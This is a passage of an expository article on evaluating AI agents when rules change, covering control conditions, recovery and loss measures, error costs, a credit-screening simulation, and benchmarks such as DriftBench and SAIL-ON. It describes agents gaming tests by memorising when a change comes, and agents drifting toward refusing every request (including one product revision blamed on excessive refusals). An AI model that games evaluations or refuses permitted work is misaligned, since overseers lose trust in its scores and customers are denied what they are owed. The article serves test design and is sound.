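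The control gives the final requirements in the first message. In each later turn, the user confirms that nothing has changed, until the conversation has as many turns as the version with changes. The user messages are also similar in total length, at about 13,200 characters in the control and 14,600 in the version with changes. The table gives mean scores for one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

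| Version | All 125 tasks | The 21 mathematics tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Final requirements in a single message | 0.778 | 0.952 |
| Same length, no changes | 0.734 | 0.667 |
| Changing requirements | 0.469 | 0.667 |

Across all tasks, the long conversation without changes (the control) lowered performance by 0.044, and the version with changes lowered it by a further 0.265, so length explains only about a seventh of the total loss. In mathematics, however, performance fell just as much in the control as in the version with changes. Without the control, a reader would have blamed the changes for that loss, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model committing to an answer too early.

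The remaining 0.265 still combines the effect of changed requirements with the difficulty of assembling the task from pieces that arrive over many turns. In the control, the agent has the complete task from the start. A third version, in which the requirements arrive one at a time and none changes, would separate the two effects.

The simulated user can also hide the effect of a change. In another experiment, with 100 interactive tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings, the agent scored 0.697 when nothing changed and 0.594 when the requirements changed. When the user restated the complete final request at the end, the score rose to 0.720, and the loss disappeared. A customer who mentions "the new 14-day limit" when asking for a refund would help the agent in the same way. The designer should therefore check whether the customers' messages state the current rule before trusting a result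 that shows no loss.

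## Scoring the drop, the recovery and the cost of errors

An agent's accuracy in a rule-change run is usually steady until the rule changes, then falls, then recovers partly or fully. Five measures describe this pattern. In the table, *s* is the agent's score on a request (1 if right, 0 if wrong), *r* is the reference solver's score on the same request, and a window is a fixed number of requests, such as ten.

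| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Level before the change | *B* = average *s* over the last window before the change |
| Immediate drop | *D* = *B* − average *s* over the first window after the change |
| Time to recover | *T* = number of requests after the change until the average *s* comes within a set tolerance of the average *r* and stays there |
| Final level | *F* = average *s* over the last window of the run |
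| Total loss | *L* = sum of (*r* − *s*) over all requests after the change |

The total loss depends on the choice of reference. A solver that knows the rule in force makes no errors, so the loss measured against it includes errors that an agent could not have avoided before it had evidence of the change. A designer can add a second reference, such as the same agent working under the new limit from the start. *L2Explorer* (2022), a test environment for lifelong learning, used a similar reference, an expert agent trained only on the task in question. In the invented example with four control runs, the agent decided 9 of 18 diagnostic cases correctly after the change. Its loss is nine cases against the solver and four against a copy that always worked under the 14-day limit.

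Recovery time needs a strict criterion because an agent can meet a loose one by guessing. An agent that flips a coin on 18 diagnostic cases will get three in a row right in about 75% of runs, and six in a row in about 11%. Runs that never recover need to be counted separately. Suppose six runs out of ten recover after 10 requests and the other four don't recover within 60. The average recovery time is 10 requests if the designer drops the four failures, and 30 if the designer counts each failure as 60.

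### Early versions in NovGrid and NovelGym

Most of these measures come from research on reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured an agent's performance under the new rule before any further learning and after one more episode, the number of steps until performance settled, and its final level. They trained a standard learning agent for 500,000 steps on a puzzle with a locked door, then changed which key opened the door. The agent's reward fell to 0.05, rose to 0.22 after one episode, and settled at 0.8 about 300,000 steps later.

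They called the first of these measures *resilience* and defined it as the agent's performance under the new rule minus a random agent's, so higher values were better. In the later dissertation, Balloch used the same name for the agent's best performance before the change minus its performance just after it, so lower values were better. The dissertation also has a combined measure, which adds the final reward before the change to the area under the reward curve after it, so an agent that was stronger before the change can outscore one that adapted better.

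Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, gave formulas for performance before the change, the immediate drop, the time to adapt and final performance. They tested four agents in a crafting game. In one change, the crafting table caught fire and the agent had to fetch water before using it. All four agents fell from complete success to zero and recovered to between 94% and 96%, but the time they took to adapt ranged from about 127,000 to 373,000 steps.

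Some of Goel and colleagues' results don't match their text, so readers should also check the numbers. They write that agents combining planning with learning adapted faster than pure learners after every change, but a pure learner was the fastest of the four after the fire. Their fifth measure, the change in the time needed to complete the task, subtracts the new time from the old. A shortcut should therefore give a positive value, but they report a negative one.

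### Reading a drop alongside the level

The size of a drop means little without the starting level. Singh and colleagues found that, on one set of command-line tasks, an unannounced change lowered Kimi-2.6's success rate by 12.4 percentage points from 73.8%, and Mistral-Large-3's by 14.3 points from 21.1%. Although the drops were similar in percentage points, Kimi-2.6 lost 17% of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost 68%.

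A better agent can have a larger drop. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks and from 7.1% to 11.1% on the altered ones, so the drop grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points. The proportional loss, *D*/*B*, stayed at about 80%.

The size of the drop does not predict the recovery either. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration. The agents could keep notes from one task to the next, and 26 unannounced changes made some of those notes wrong. The team measured how much the notes raised an agent's score. Changes to where things were stored cut this advantage by 36.0 points, and changes to which tools worked cut it by 36.6. By the fourth affected task,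 the advantage was only 0.2 points below its earlier level after the storage changes, but still 8.7 points below after the tool changes. The two kinds of change were tested in different applications, which may explain part of the difference.

Huang and colleagues also score how soon an agent's notes are right again:

recovery score = 100 × (*N* − *k* + 1) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of tasks from the change until the next change or the end of the run, and *k* is the first task after which the notes are fully correct. Fully correct notes contain every new fact, as well as every old fact that they had correct before the change and that is still true. If the notes never become fully correct, the score is 0.

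An agent that corrects its notes after the third task scores 50 if the next change comes after four tasks, and 83 if it comes after twelve. Comparing scores is therefore fair only between models that face the same schedule. The score also does not count later mistakes, so an agent that corrects its notes and then adds errors to them keeps its score.

Fast first reactions and good recoveries came from different models. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on the recovery score but tenth on the share of new facts recorded after the first affected task. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second on that share but ninth on recovery.

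### The reference has to change with the rule

An agent that keeps an outdated rule accumulates losses at a steady rate. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on agents for scientific discovery, includes a short proof that if the old method loses at least *ε* more per step than the best one available, keeping it for *d* steps adds a loss of at least *d* × *ε*. In the refund office, the 30-day limit causes 0.3 errors per request after the change, so keeping it for 60 requests causes 18 errors.

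Studies of online learning often use a different reference. For example, *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) compares a model's total loss with that of the single adviser who performed best over the whole sequence. This reference would be misleading in a rule-change test. The best single limit over all 100 refund requests is 14 days. An agent that always applied it would match this reference but make 12 more errors than a solver that switches limits at request 41.

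### Why a product of scores falls as changes are added

Some tests with several changes score the whole sequence at once. Xu and colleagues count a chain of versions as correct only if the agent solves all of them, and Ye's set-shifting accuracy multiplies the scores from successive periods. Such scores fall as the sequence gets longer, even if the agent does equally well throughout. If an agent solves each of *n* versions independently with probability *p*, it solves them all with probability *p*^*n*.

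| Versions in the chain | Chance of solving all of them at 80% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

An agent that solves each task with 80% probability solves all five only 33% of the time, even if the rule never changes. The fall from 80% to 33% is therefore not evidence that the agent copes worse with each change, and the no-change control has to be as long as the test with changes.

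In practice, an agent's results on different versions are rarely independent. An agent that always fails on the same fifth of the chains completes 80% of them, while one that fails on a different fifth for each of the five versions completes none. Accuracy per version is 80% in both cases, so a report needs to give both that figure and the share of chains completed. The share completed is more useful when a single failure spoils the whole result, as when one wrong month makes a set of annual accounts wrong.

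### Three agents in the refund office

Suppose three agents decide the first 40 refund requests correctly. After the limit falls from 30 days to 14, one agent keeps applying the old limit. Another applies the old limit for ten more requests and then switches to the new one. The third refuses every request. The table shows the expected results if the kinds of request are spread evenly over the run.

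| | Keeps the 30-day limit | Adapts after ten requests | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors after the change | 18 | about 3 | 30 |
| Correct out of all 100 requests | 82% | 97% | 70% |
| Correct in the first ten after the change | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Correct in the last 50 | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Diagnostic cases correct after the change | 0 of 18 | about 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Other cases correct after the change | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 12 of 42 |
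| Improper refunds | 18 | about 3 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The agent that refuses everything turns away all 30 customers who are owed a refund. But it makes no improper refunds and gets every diagnostic case right, so those two measures, even together, would rank it above the agent that adapted. It would also pass the check that it had settled on the 30-day limit before the change.

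The problem shows up in accuracy on the other 42 cases and in two error rates. The rate of improper refunds is the share of requests the agent paid, out of those it should have refused. The rate of wrongful refusals is the share it refused, out of those it should have paid. After the change, the first agent has an improper refund rate of 60% and a wrongful refusal rate of 0%. The second agent's rates are 10% and 0%, and the third's are 0% and 100%.

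Which errors matter more depends on their cost. If an improper refund costs the office *p* and a wrongful refusal costs it *q*, the agent that keeps the old limit costs 18*p*, the one that adapts after ten requests costs 3*p*, and the one that refuses everything costs 30*q*. Refusing everything is therefore cheaper than keeping the old limit once *p* is more than about 1.7 times *q*, but cheaper than adapting after ten requests only if *p* is more than ten times *q*.

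Errors of the same kind can also differ in cost, since a wrong payment may be for $5 or $500. *AdaExploreBench* reports one score for picking the best action and another that gives partial credit according to earnings. The second score is 2 to 5 points lower than the first for the three strongest models, and 8 to 22 points lower for the rest. Wang and colleagues infer that weaker models make more mistakes and costlier ones.

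Part of that difference comes from how the two scores are scaled, because random choices would get 25% on the first and 0 on the second. Dividing the lost earnings by the number of mistakes accounts for this. By that measure, an average mistake by Llama 3.1 8B loses about as much as a random wrong choice, and one by Gemini 3.8 Flash loses about 80% as much. The inference holds, but the effect is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

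### A credit-screening simulation with two error rates

An automated system can drift towards the behaviour of the third refund agent if its feedback shows only one kind of error. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation of credit screening. A screening program receives alerts that link a name to an official designation, bad press or political office, and it either flags or clears each case. At first, the rule is to flag a case if the type of alert counts and the person holds at least 25% through the first company in a chain of ownership.

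The rule then changes in one of three ways, each at three levels of severity.

| Family of change | New rule | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The 25% threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50% | Change a number |
| Scope | Some types of alert, such as minor press reports, no longer count | Remove those types |
| Structure | The threshold applies to the effective stake, found by multiplying the stakes along the chain | Replace the whole check |

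For example, a person who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of the applicant has an effective stake of 24%. The old rule flags this case and the new structural rule clears it. All three families cause the same symptom, a rise in the old program's false alarms.

Akhtyamov tracked two error rates. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of cases the program flagged among those it should have cleared, and the *missed-flag rate* is the share it cleared among those it should have flagged. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they found nearly all false alarms but left most missed flags undetected.

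A search procedure proposed repairs, either small edits to the existing check or replacements for it. In the full system, a repair had to pass a test on past cases, which Akhtyamov had relabelled by applying the new rule to the stored facts. To pass, it had to reduce the kind of error that had prompted it by a statistically significant amount and turn no more than 0.5% of the previously correct decisions into errors.

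The simulation compared ten set-ups, or *arms*, in ten runs for each family and severity. The table shows the averages for scope changes of medium severity. Extra errors, the total loss against a reference solver, are the errors an arm made during the adaptation period beyond those the correct program made.

| Arm | False alarms | Missed flags | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule change | 2.0% | 1.9% | not applicable |
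| Rule change, no repair | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
| Correct program from the start of the change | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Correct program 2,000 cases later, as if from an engineer | 2.0% | 1.8% | 455 |
| Edits and replacements, judged only on visible errors | 2.0% | 79.7% | 940 |
| Edits and replacements, tested on past cases with outdated labels | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
| Replacements only, tested on relabelled cases | 36.9% | 1.8% | 780 |
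| Edits only, tested on relabelled cases | 3.7% | 1.8% | 266 |
| Edits only, with more attempts | 2.0% | 1.8% | 111 |
| Edits and replacements, tested on relabelled cases | 2.0% | 1.8% | 236 |

The arm that relied on visible errors recovered completely on false alarms, but it did so by flagging less, and it missed most of the cases it should have flagged. It also made more errors during the adaptation period than the arm that did nothing. Across all three families, it ended 49 of 90 runs with a missed-flag rate above 10%. Threshold changes did little harm because raising the threshold was the right repair and also removed the visible errors.

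One rejected proposal shows how the test on relabelled cases prevented this. After a structural change, the search proposed to stop counting official designations. That would have removed 287 false alarms and added only four. But the program would also have got wrong 864 (12.9%) of the 6,696 decisions it had been getting right, so the test rejected the proposal.

With outdated labels, the test rejected all 8,490 proposed repairs, including 470 that were exactly correct. Under the old rule, a correct repair looks like a new source of errors. Relabelling solves this only if someone has written the new rule correctly. Otherwise, the system would adapt to the mistake.

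The test could also be too strict. After the most severe structural change, the correct replacement altered so many decisions that random noise pushed it past the 0.5% limit, so the full system recovered in only five of ten runs. With a 1% limit, it recovered in all ten and accepted no harmful repairs.

The simulation used no language model. The simulated agent was a fixed program with 2% of its decisions reversed at random, and the repairs came from a random search over a list that always contained the correct repair. The cases were synthetic, and the 5% review rate was an assumption. The results show how a score can improve while a screen gets worse, but they don't show how often this would happen with an agent built on a language model.

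*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) offers some evidence of a similar trade-off in such an agent. It describes successive revisions of TaoLive's digital avatar agent, whose work includes payments and returns. One revision added several new rules and a tool for refusing requests. Accuracy rose sharply to 92.1, but a separate score for effectiveness was only 84.2, which the developers attributed to excessive refusals. The next revision listed seven situations in which the agent should not refuse. Effectiveness rose to 92.8, and accuracy was 92.6.

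### Reporting several measures together

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) proposes separate figures for how many interactions an agent needs before it is reliably right again, whether it still respects safety and privacy rules, and how many previously solved tasks it now fails. It asks for absolute rates alongside ratios, the number of cases behind each figure, and the threshold that defines reliable success. A refund test can follow the same pattern. An invented result might read:

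- The agent had settled on the 30-day limit in 18 of 20 runs, and the other figures cover those 18.
- It adopted the 14-day limit in 14 runs, after a median of nine requests, and never did in the other four.
- After the change, it paid 20% of the requests it should have refused and refused 2% of those it should have paid. In the no-change control, the figures were 1% and 2%.
- It made 6.7 more errors per run than the reference solver.

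Designers need to count the runs that never adapted because an average can be a value that hardly any run produced. After the most severe structural change in the credit simulation, the full system's average false-alarm rate was 18.1%, but half of its runs had fully recovered, to about 2%, and the others had stayed at about 34%. In the arm judged only on visible errors, the missed-flag rate after the medium scope change ranged from 2.1% to 98.7%. When runs differ this much, a designer should show every run or at least the range.

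If a test has several rule versions, each version also needs its own figures. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) generally uses a single value for each measure, which is easier to read but leaves things out. It uses only the first two tasks in a sequence to calculate how much earlier learning helps with a new task, so that this measure stays interpretable. Scoring a refund test with three changes of limit that way would lose most of the information.

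Combining different measures into one score hides differences between agents. Huang and colleagues average seven measures, and Claude Opus 5.5 comes out just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, at 56.4 against 55.8. Claude did better on the first task after a change (46.8 against 42.1), but GPT-6 Astra did better over all tasks (77.5 against 75.0) and had the higher recovery score. An office might reasonably choose Claude if its rules change every week, but GPT-6 Astra if they change once a year.

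When a buyer needs a single ranking, the designer can publish the cost assigned to each kind of error and the point at which the ranking would change. For the three refund agents, the designer would report that the agent that adapted after ten requests is the cheapest unless an improper refund costs more than ten times as much as a wrongful refusal. An office that knows its own costs can then check whether the ranking applies to it.

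## Preventing agents from learning the changes in advance

Developers can overfit an agent to a rule-change test just as they can to a static one. They can train it on the list of changes if that list is public. If the change always comes at the same point, the agent can learn to change its behavior then without detecting the new rules.

Suppose developers train an agent on many runs of the refund office in which the limit always falls from 30 days to 14 at request 41. The agent could learn to count to 40 and then refuse every request made more than 14 days after purchase. It would score 100 out of 100, the same as an agent that adapts. Altering the test reveals that the agent is only counting, but some alterations reveal this much better than others.

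| Altered test | Expected errors by the agent that memorised the change |
|---|---|
| The limit falls to 14 days at request 53 | about 4 |
| The limit falls to 7 days at request 41 | about 15 |
| The limit stays at 30 days | 18 |

An agent that was following the old limit has no reason yet to refuse the customer in the first diagnostic case after an unannounced change. If it usually refuses anyway, it has probably learned the schedule or found a clue that the designer left by accident.

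### Five defences and their costs

| Defence | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret changes | Training on the exact changes in the test | Outsiders cannot check the changes or the answers |
| Random timing | Switching at a memorised point | Some runs have few cases after the change |
| Whole kinds of change held out | Passing by knowing one familiar form of change | Developers have fewer kinds to train on |
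| Generated changes | Memorising a finite list | People have to check each change and its answers |
| Runs with no change or an irrelevant one | Passing by abandoning rules too readily | The test needs more runs |

Random timing works best when an agent can't use the number of requests so far to predict when the change will come. If the change is equally likely at any request from 41 to 60, an agent that knows this and has seen no change through request 59 can be sure it will come at request 60. A constant chance of change at each request avoids this. With a 2% chance per request from request 21 onward, about 20% of 100-request runs have no change and can serve as controls. In about 4% of runs, the change comes in the last ten requests, leaving at most about three diagnostic cases. The designer can draw the change points once, in secret, and use the same ones for every agent.

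Holding out whole kinds of change is a stricter test than holding out individual changes. An agent trained on limits of 30, 21 and 14 days may well handle a limit of 10, much as the CoinRun agents handled new levels after training on enough old ones. But it might still miss that refunds above $200 now need a supervisor's approval. To test all five kinds of rule change this way, developers would have to train five agents, each without one kind, and the results would still cover only those five kinds.

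A program can generate many candidate rule changes, but most of the work comes afterward. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) describes a program that alters an abstract model of a game. A developer uses it to generate at least 100 or so candidates, picks a promising one, writes it into the game and tests its effect on an existing agent. This took two to four hours per change, excluding the time to write the model. At that rate, a set of 50 changes would take 100 to 200 hours.

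Some of the resulting Monopoly rules had unexpected effects. The existing agent won slightly more often when players lost $500 for passing "Go", but almost never won when owners could collect rent only while in jail.

Bercasio and colleagues count a change as viable only if it clearly raises or lowers the existing agent's win rate. This is a sensible way to find changes that matter, but it discards irrelevant changes, which are worth keeping because a designer needs them as controls.

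### False alarms and the skill-drift benchmark

A test in which the rules always change can reward an agent for abandoning them at the slightest sign of a change. Suppose the refund office's auditor reviews every decision and gives the wrong verdict on one in ten. One agent drops the 30-day limit after the auditor marks a single payment at 15 to 30 days "wrong", while another waits for two such marks in a row.

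| | Switches after one mark | Switches after two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of improper payments before it adopts a real change | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Chance that it drops a valid limit during 100 requests with no change | 96% | 23% |

The hasty agent makes about one fewer error on the cases after a change. The requests before the change may reveal its haste, but an agent that has learned when changes tend to come can be cautious until then and hasty afterwards. Detecting such an agent requires a run in which the change never comes.

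Researchers who study changes in games measure such false alarms in two ways. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, counts a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports a change after it has happened and not before. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) runs the detector in the unchanged environment and counts its alarms.

Neither measure shows whether an agent can ignore a change that doesn't matter. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) presents DriftBench, a benchmark for this. It concerns *skills*, written procedures that an agent stores and reuses, for instance to deploy a web service. A skill goes out of date when the software or web addresses it relies on change. But a change to a version number that the skill mentions only in a comment makes no difference.

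DriftBench has 880 pairs of old and new conditions. Of these, 281 change something the skill depends on. Fan and colleagues took 107 of these changes from real software registries and release notes and had a language model propose the rest. The other 599 pairs are controls of three kinds, each with an equivalent in the refund office.

| Control in DriftBench | Number | Equivalent in the refund office |
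|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 49 | The office sends out the same policy again |
| Only the formatting changes | 300 | The office reorders the sections of the policy |
| A value changes, but the skill does not depend on it | 250 | The office changes the phone number in the policy |

The team's own monitor, SkillGuard, uses a language model to identify which values a skill relies on, then checks whether those values have changed. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, so its true false-alarm rate on cases like these is probably below 0.6%. Fan and colleagues report a 40% false-alarm rate for a method that checks every value it finds.

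The 40% false-alarm rate probably comes from a smaller set of cases than the full benchmark. The same method detected 30% of the real changes, and 60% of its alarms were correct. On the full benchmark, a 40% false-alarm rate would mean about 240 false alarms and 84 correct ones, so only 26% of the alarms would be correct, not 60%. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

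A low false-alarm rate does not by itself show that a checker works. One checker in the comparison raised no false alarms because it never detected anything. SkillGuard detected 76% of known changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. On 49 real skills under live conditions, it missed 10 of the 22 that were out of date and flagged two of the 27 that had seemed current. Reviewers later judged that those two were also out of date, but Fan and colleagues kept the original figures as their main result.

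DriftBench tests monitors that read documents, not agents in the middle of a task, so it doesn't show how readily an agent would abandon a rule it was using. Its controls would still suit a rule-change test. A designer needs a fair number of control runs, because an agent that raises no false alarms in 20 control runs could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 14% per run (at 95% confidence).

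### SAIL-ON and its Monopoly test bed

Between 2019 and 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) combined several of these defences in its SAIL-ON research programme. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA criticised evaluations in which researchers invent the changes that their own systems have to handle. It assigned one set of teams to invent the changes and another to build the systems, and asked for generators that produced unpredictable changes rather than selecting them from a long prepared list.

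*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reviews the programme. DARPA chose ten teams to design agents and six to evaluate them, with a "firewall" between the two groups. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so no team could tailor its agent to one game. By the end, the agents faced eight types of change, from new objects to new goals, in three domains plus a military one.

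One of the domains was Monopoly, which ran on a simulator called GNOME. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the simulator as it stood in about 2020. Agent teams could download it with a sample generator of changes, but the evaluators kept the generator for the real tests secret, along with its library of 45 to 50 changes.

The public examples of possible changes include using three to five dice instead of two and extending a tax square over five squares. Changing a property's colour could matter a great deal or not at all. In ordinary Monopoly, a player must own both dark blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building on either. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build on it at once. If both turn lime green, play continues as before, so this change would make a good irrelevant control.

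An agent played a series of games against three opponents that followed fixed strategies. In a series of 40, for example, the first nine games might use the ordinary rules and the other 31 might use the changed ones. The teams did not know when the change would come, and its timing varied within a narrow range. The evaluators compared the share of games won before the change with the share won afterwards, both overall and towards the end of the series. The agent also had to signal when it was confident that something had changed.

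SAIL-ON measured false alarms as the share of trials in which an agent signalled a change before there was one. This share rises with the number of games played before the change. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm per game will give a false alarm in 9% of trials if the change comes after nine games, and in 39% if it comes after 50.

To measure adaptation, the programme compared each agent with a baseline, a strong agent that had no means of adapting:

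reaction performance = agent's performance after the change / baseline's performance before it

task improvement = agent's performance after the change / (agent's + baseline's performance after it)

Suppose an agent's win rate falls from 80% to 60% after a change, while the baseline's falls from 60% to 40%. The agent's reaction performance is 60/60, or 100%. Its task improvement is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, where 50% would mean a tie. Both scores look good, although the agent lost as many points as a baseline that can't adapt. An agent can score well on either measure just by being good at the original game.

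The same problem affects the best-documented Monopoly result. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that looked one move ahead and updated its estimates of rents, dice and other features as it played. An independent evaluator tested it in trials of 100 games each. The table compares the agent with its best rival. "Detected" means that an agent signalled the change without an earlier false alarm.

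| Change | Detected: agent | Detected: best rival | Games won: agent | Games won: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| New objects or actions, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| New objects or actions, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| New objects or actions, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Altered attributes, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Altered attributes, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
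| Altered attributes, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Altered layout or colour sets, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Altered layout or colour sets, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Altered layout or colour sets, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent won more games than its best rival in eight of the nine categories. But its lead was 13 points before any change and averaged 12 points afterwards, so it was a better Monopoly player without clearly being better at adapting. It detected far more changes (56% on average against 32%), yet its win rate fell by about as much as the rival's. Holder and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole programme that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting it. Some agents coped because their methods did not rely on what had changed.

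The difficulty labels were also unreliable. The agent won more games under "hard" changes to the layout than under "easy" ones, and more under "medium" changes to attributes than with no change. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. Each new set of secret changes may therefore be harder or easier than the last.

A later evaluation also hid the agent's design from the evaluators, so that they could not aim changes at its weaknesses. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports that its Monopoly agent faced more than 20 changes of each of three types and handled them "perfectly". It also notes that, because of the dice, the agent sometimes went through the whole evaluation without performing a particular action. If a change affects only that action, a good win rate is not evidence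 that the agent adapted to the change.

### Training on changing rules

Some developers now want agents to train on changing rules as well as face them in tests. Patronus AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, announced "generative simulators" on 17 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Patronus AI's *Generative Simulators* describes a method in which one language model writes a task, chooses the tools for it and writes the scoring function. A second model rejects tasks that do not suit the agent's current ability. After each round of training, the second model analyses the agent's failures and sends the first model instructions on what to make harder or easier.

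The company says training in its environments has raised task completion by 10% to 20% in areas such as software engineering and customer service. Its co-founder Rebecca Qian told VentureBeat that agents learn to cheat when environments are static, and that the simulators are "moving targets". The paper contains no experiments, and neither account describes a test on kinds of change left out of training.

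The published method also differs from the announcement. SD Times reported that the simulators update the rules of their world over time, but in the published algorithm the task, tools and scoring change only between attempts. An agent trained this way would practise reading new rules, but not dropping a rule partway through an attempt.

An agent can overfit even with an endless supply of tasks, by learning patterns in how the generator produces them. If the simulator also adjusts the difficulty to suit each agent, two agents' scores are not comparable. A developer who wants to show progress would need a fixed set of changes from another source.

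*Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World's Intelligence* (2026) previews a model that predicts how digital environments behave. Patronus AI reports that its model beat two frontier models in four of five domains, using public benchmarks in areas such as coding and dialogue. This comparison doesn't measure how well an agent trained with the model would adapt to new rules.

Patronus AI also set a theme for the OpenEnv Hackathon, a two-day competition in San Francisco in March 2026. OpenEnv is a framework for building training environments. The theme, which carried a $10,000 prize, asked for consumer tasks in which data formats, software interfaces and policies change. The main judging gave 40% of the marks for the environment's originality and challenge, 30% for presentation, 20% for evidence that training raised rewards, and 10% for the reward and training set-up. None of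 the criteria mentioned performance on unseen changes.

*DriftPA*, an entry on this theme, tests an agent that manages a person's calendar, email and bookings. Partway through, the field "party_size" becomes "guests", and the notice required to cancel a booking goes from two hours to four. If these are the only changes, an agent could memorise both in advance. The developers advertise a "training gap" of 31 points, which is the difference between an untrained agent's average reward (−9.55) and the best possible reward (22.0), so it measures potential improvement rather than improvement from training.

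*OrgOS Enterprise Workflow RL Environment*, from another OpenEnv competition, renames fields and tightens policies between episodes. Its developers say this forces agents "to generalize rather than memorize". That depends on how varied the changes are, and to support the claim they would need results on kinds of change that were held out from training.

None of these projects has shown that gains from training on changing rules carry over to unseen kinds of change. SAIL-ON comes closest to testing this, since teams developed their agents with public examples of changes and the agents then faced secret ones. But its Monopoly agents were not language models, and the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of practice on the public examples from the effect of the agents' design.

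A direct experiment would train one agent on changing rules and another on fixed rules for the same number of steps. Both would then face a kind of rule change that neither had seen, as well as runs with no change. The runs with no change are essential because an agent that sees a change in every training episode may learn to expect one. If that agent handles new changes better but also abandons valid rules more often, it has become quicker to doubt rules in general, and an office whose policies rarely change might be better off with the agent trained on fixed rules.

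### Secrecy and outside checking

Hiding the changes makes them hard to memorise, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that it also made SAIL-ON's results difficult for peer reviewers to verify. They still consider the secrecy essential. It also made the results less useful to the teams. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues knew only the category and difficulty of the changes their agent faced, so they could not find out which change had cut its win rate to 29%, or whether the agent or the test was at fault.

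Letting outsiders check the tasks matters more for a simulated institution than for a board game, where the simulator determines the winner. In the refund office, the right answer depends on how someone reads the policy. Auditors found faults in half of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks, which they could check because the tasks were public.

GNOME's evaluators partly addressed this problem by periodically releasing small sets of changes they had already used. The teams could study their failures, and the next evaluation used changes that were still secret. If the evaluator also releases the answers and logs, outsiders can check old results. But the supply of secret changes shrinks with each release, so an evaluator who starts with 50 and releases ten after each round will run out after five rounds.

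New changes may also be harder or easier than the ones they replace. To estimate the difference, the evaluator can run a few unchanged agents on both sets. If these agents average 70% on the old set and 60% on the new one, a new agent that scores 65% on the new set would probably have scored higher on the old one.

Before releasing the rules and answers, the evaluator can let an independent auditor check them confidentially. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret files before the test. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a small edit to the file produces a different one. When the evaluator releases the files, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody altered them after seeing the results, though this doesn't show that the answers were right.

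Secrecy also depends on what the agent can see. Kejriwal and Thomas write that their evaluations always needed some good faith, because an agent might detect a change from an incidental feature of the software instead of from the game. Similarly, an agent could detect a change in the refund limit from a new file date or an unusual version number.

When an evaluator tests a language model that runs on its developer's servers, every policy the agent reads passes through those servers, so the developer could inspect the test or train on it. SAIL-ON's evaluators did not face this problem with the Monopoly agents. An evaluator can avoid it by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. For other models, the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not inspect the test or train on it. Without one, it is safest to treat a set of changes as public after its first use.
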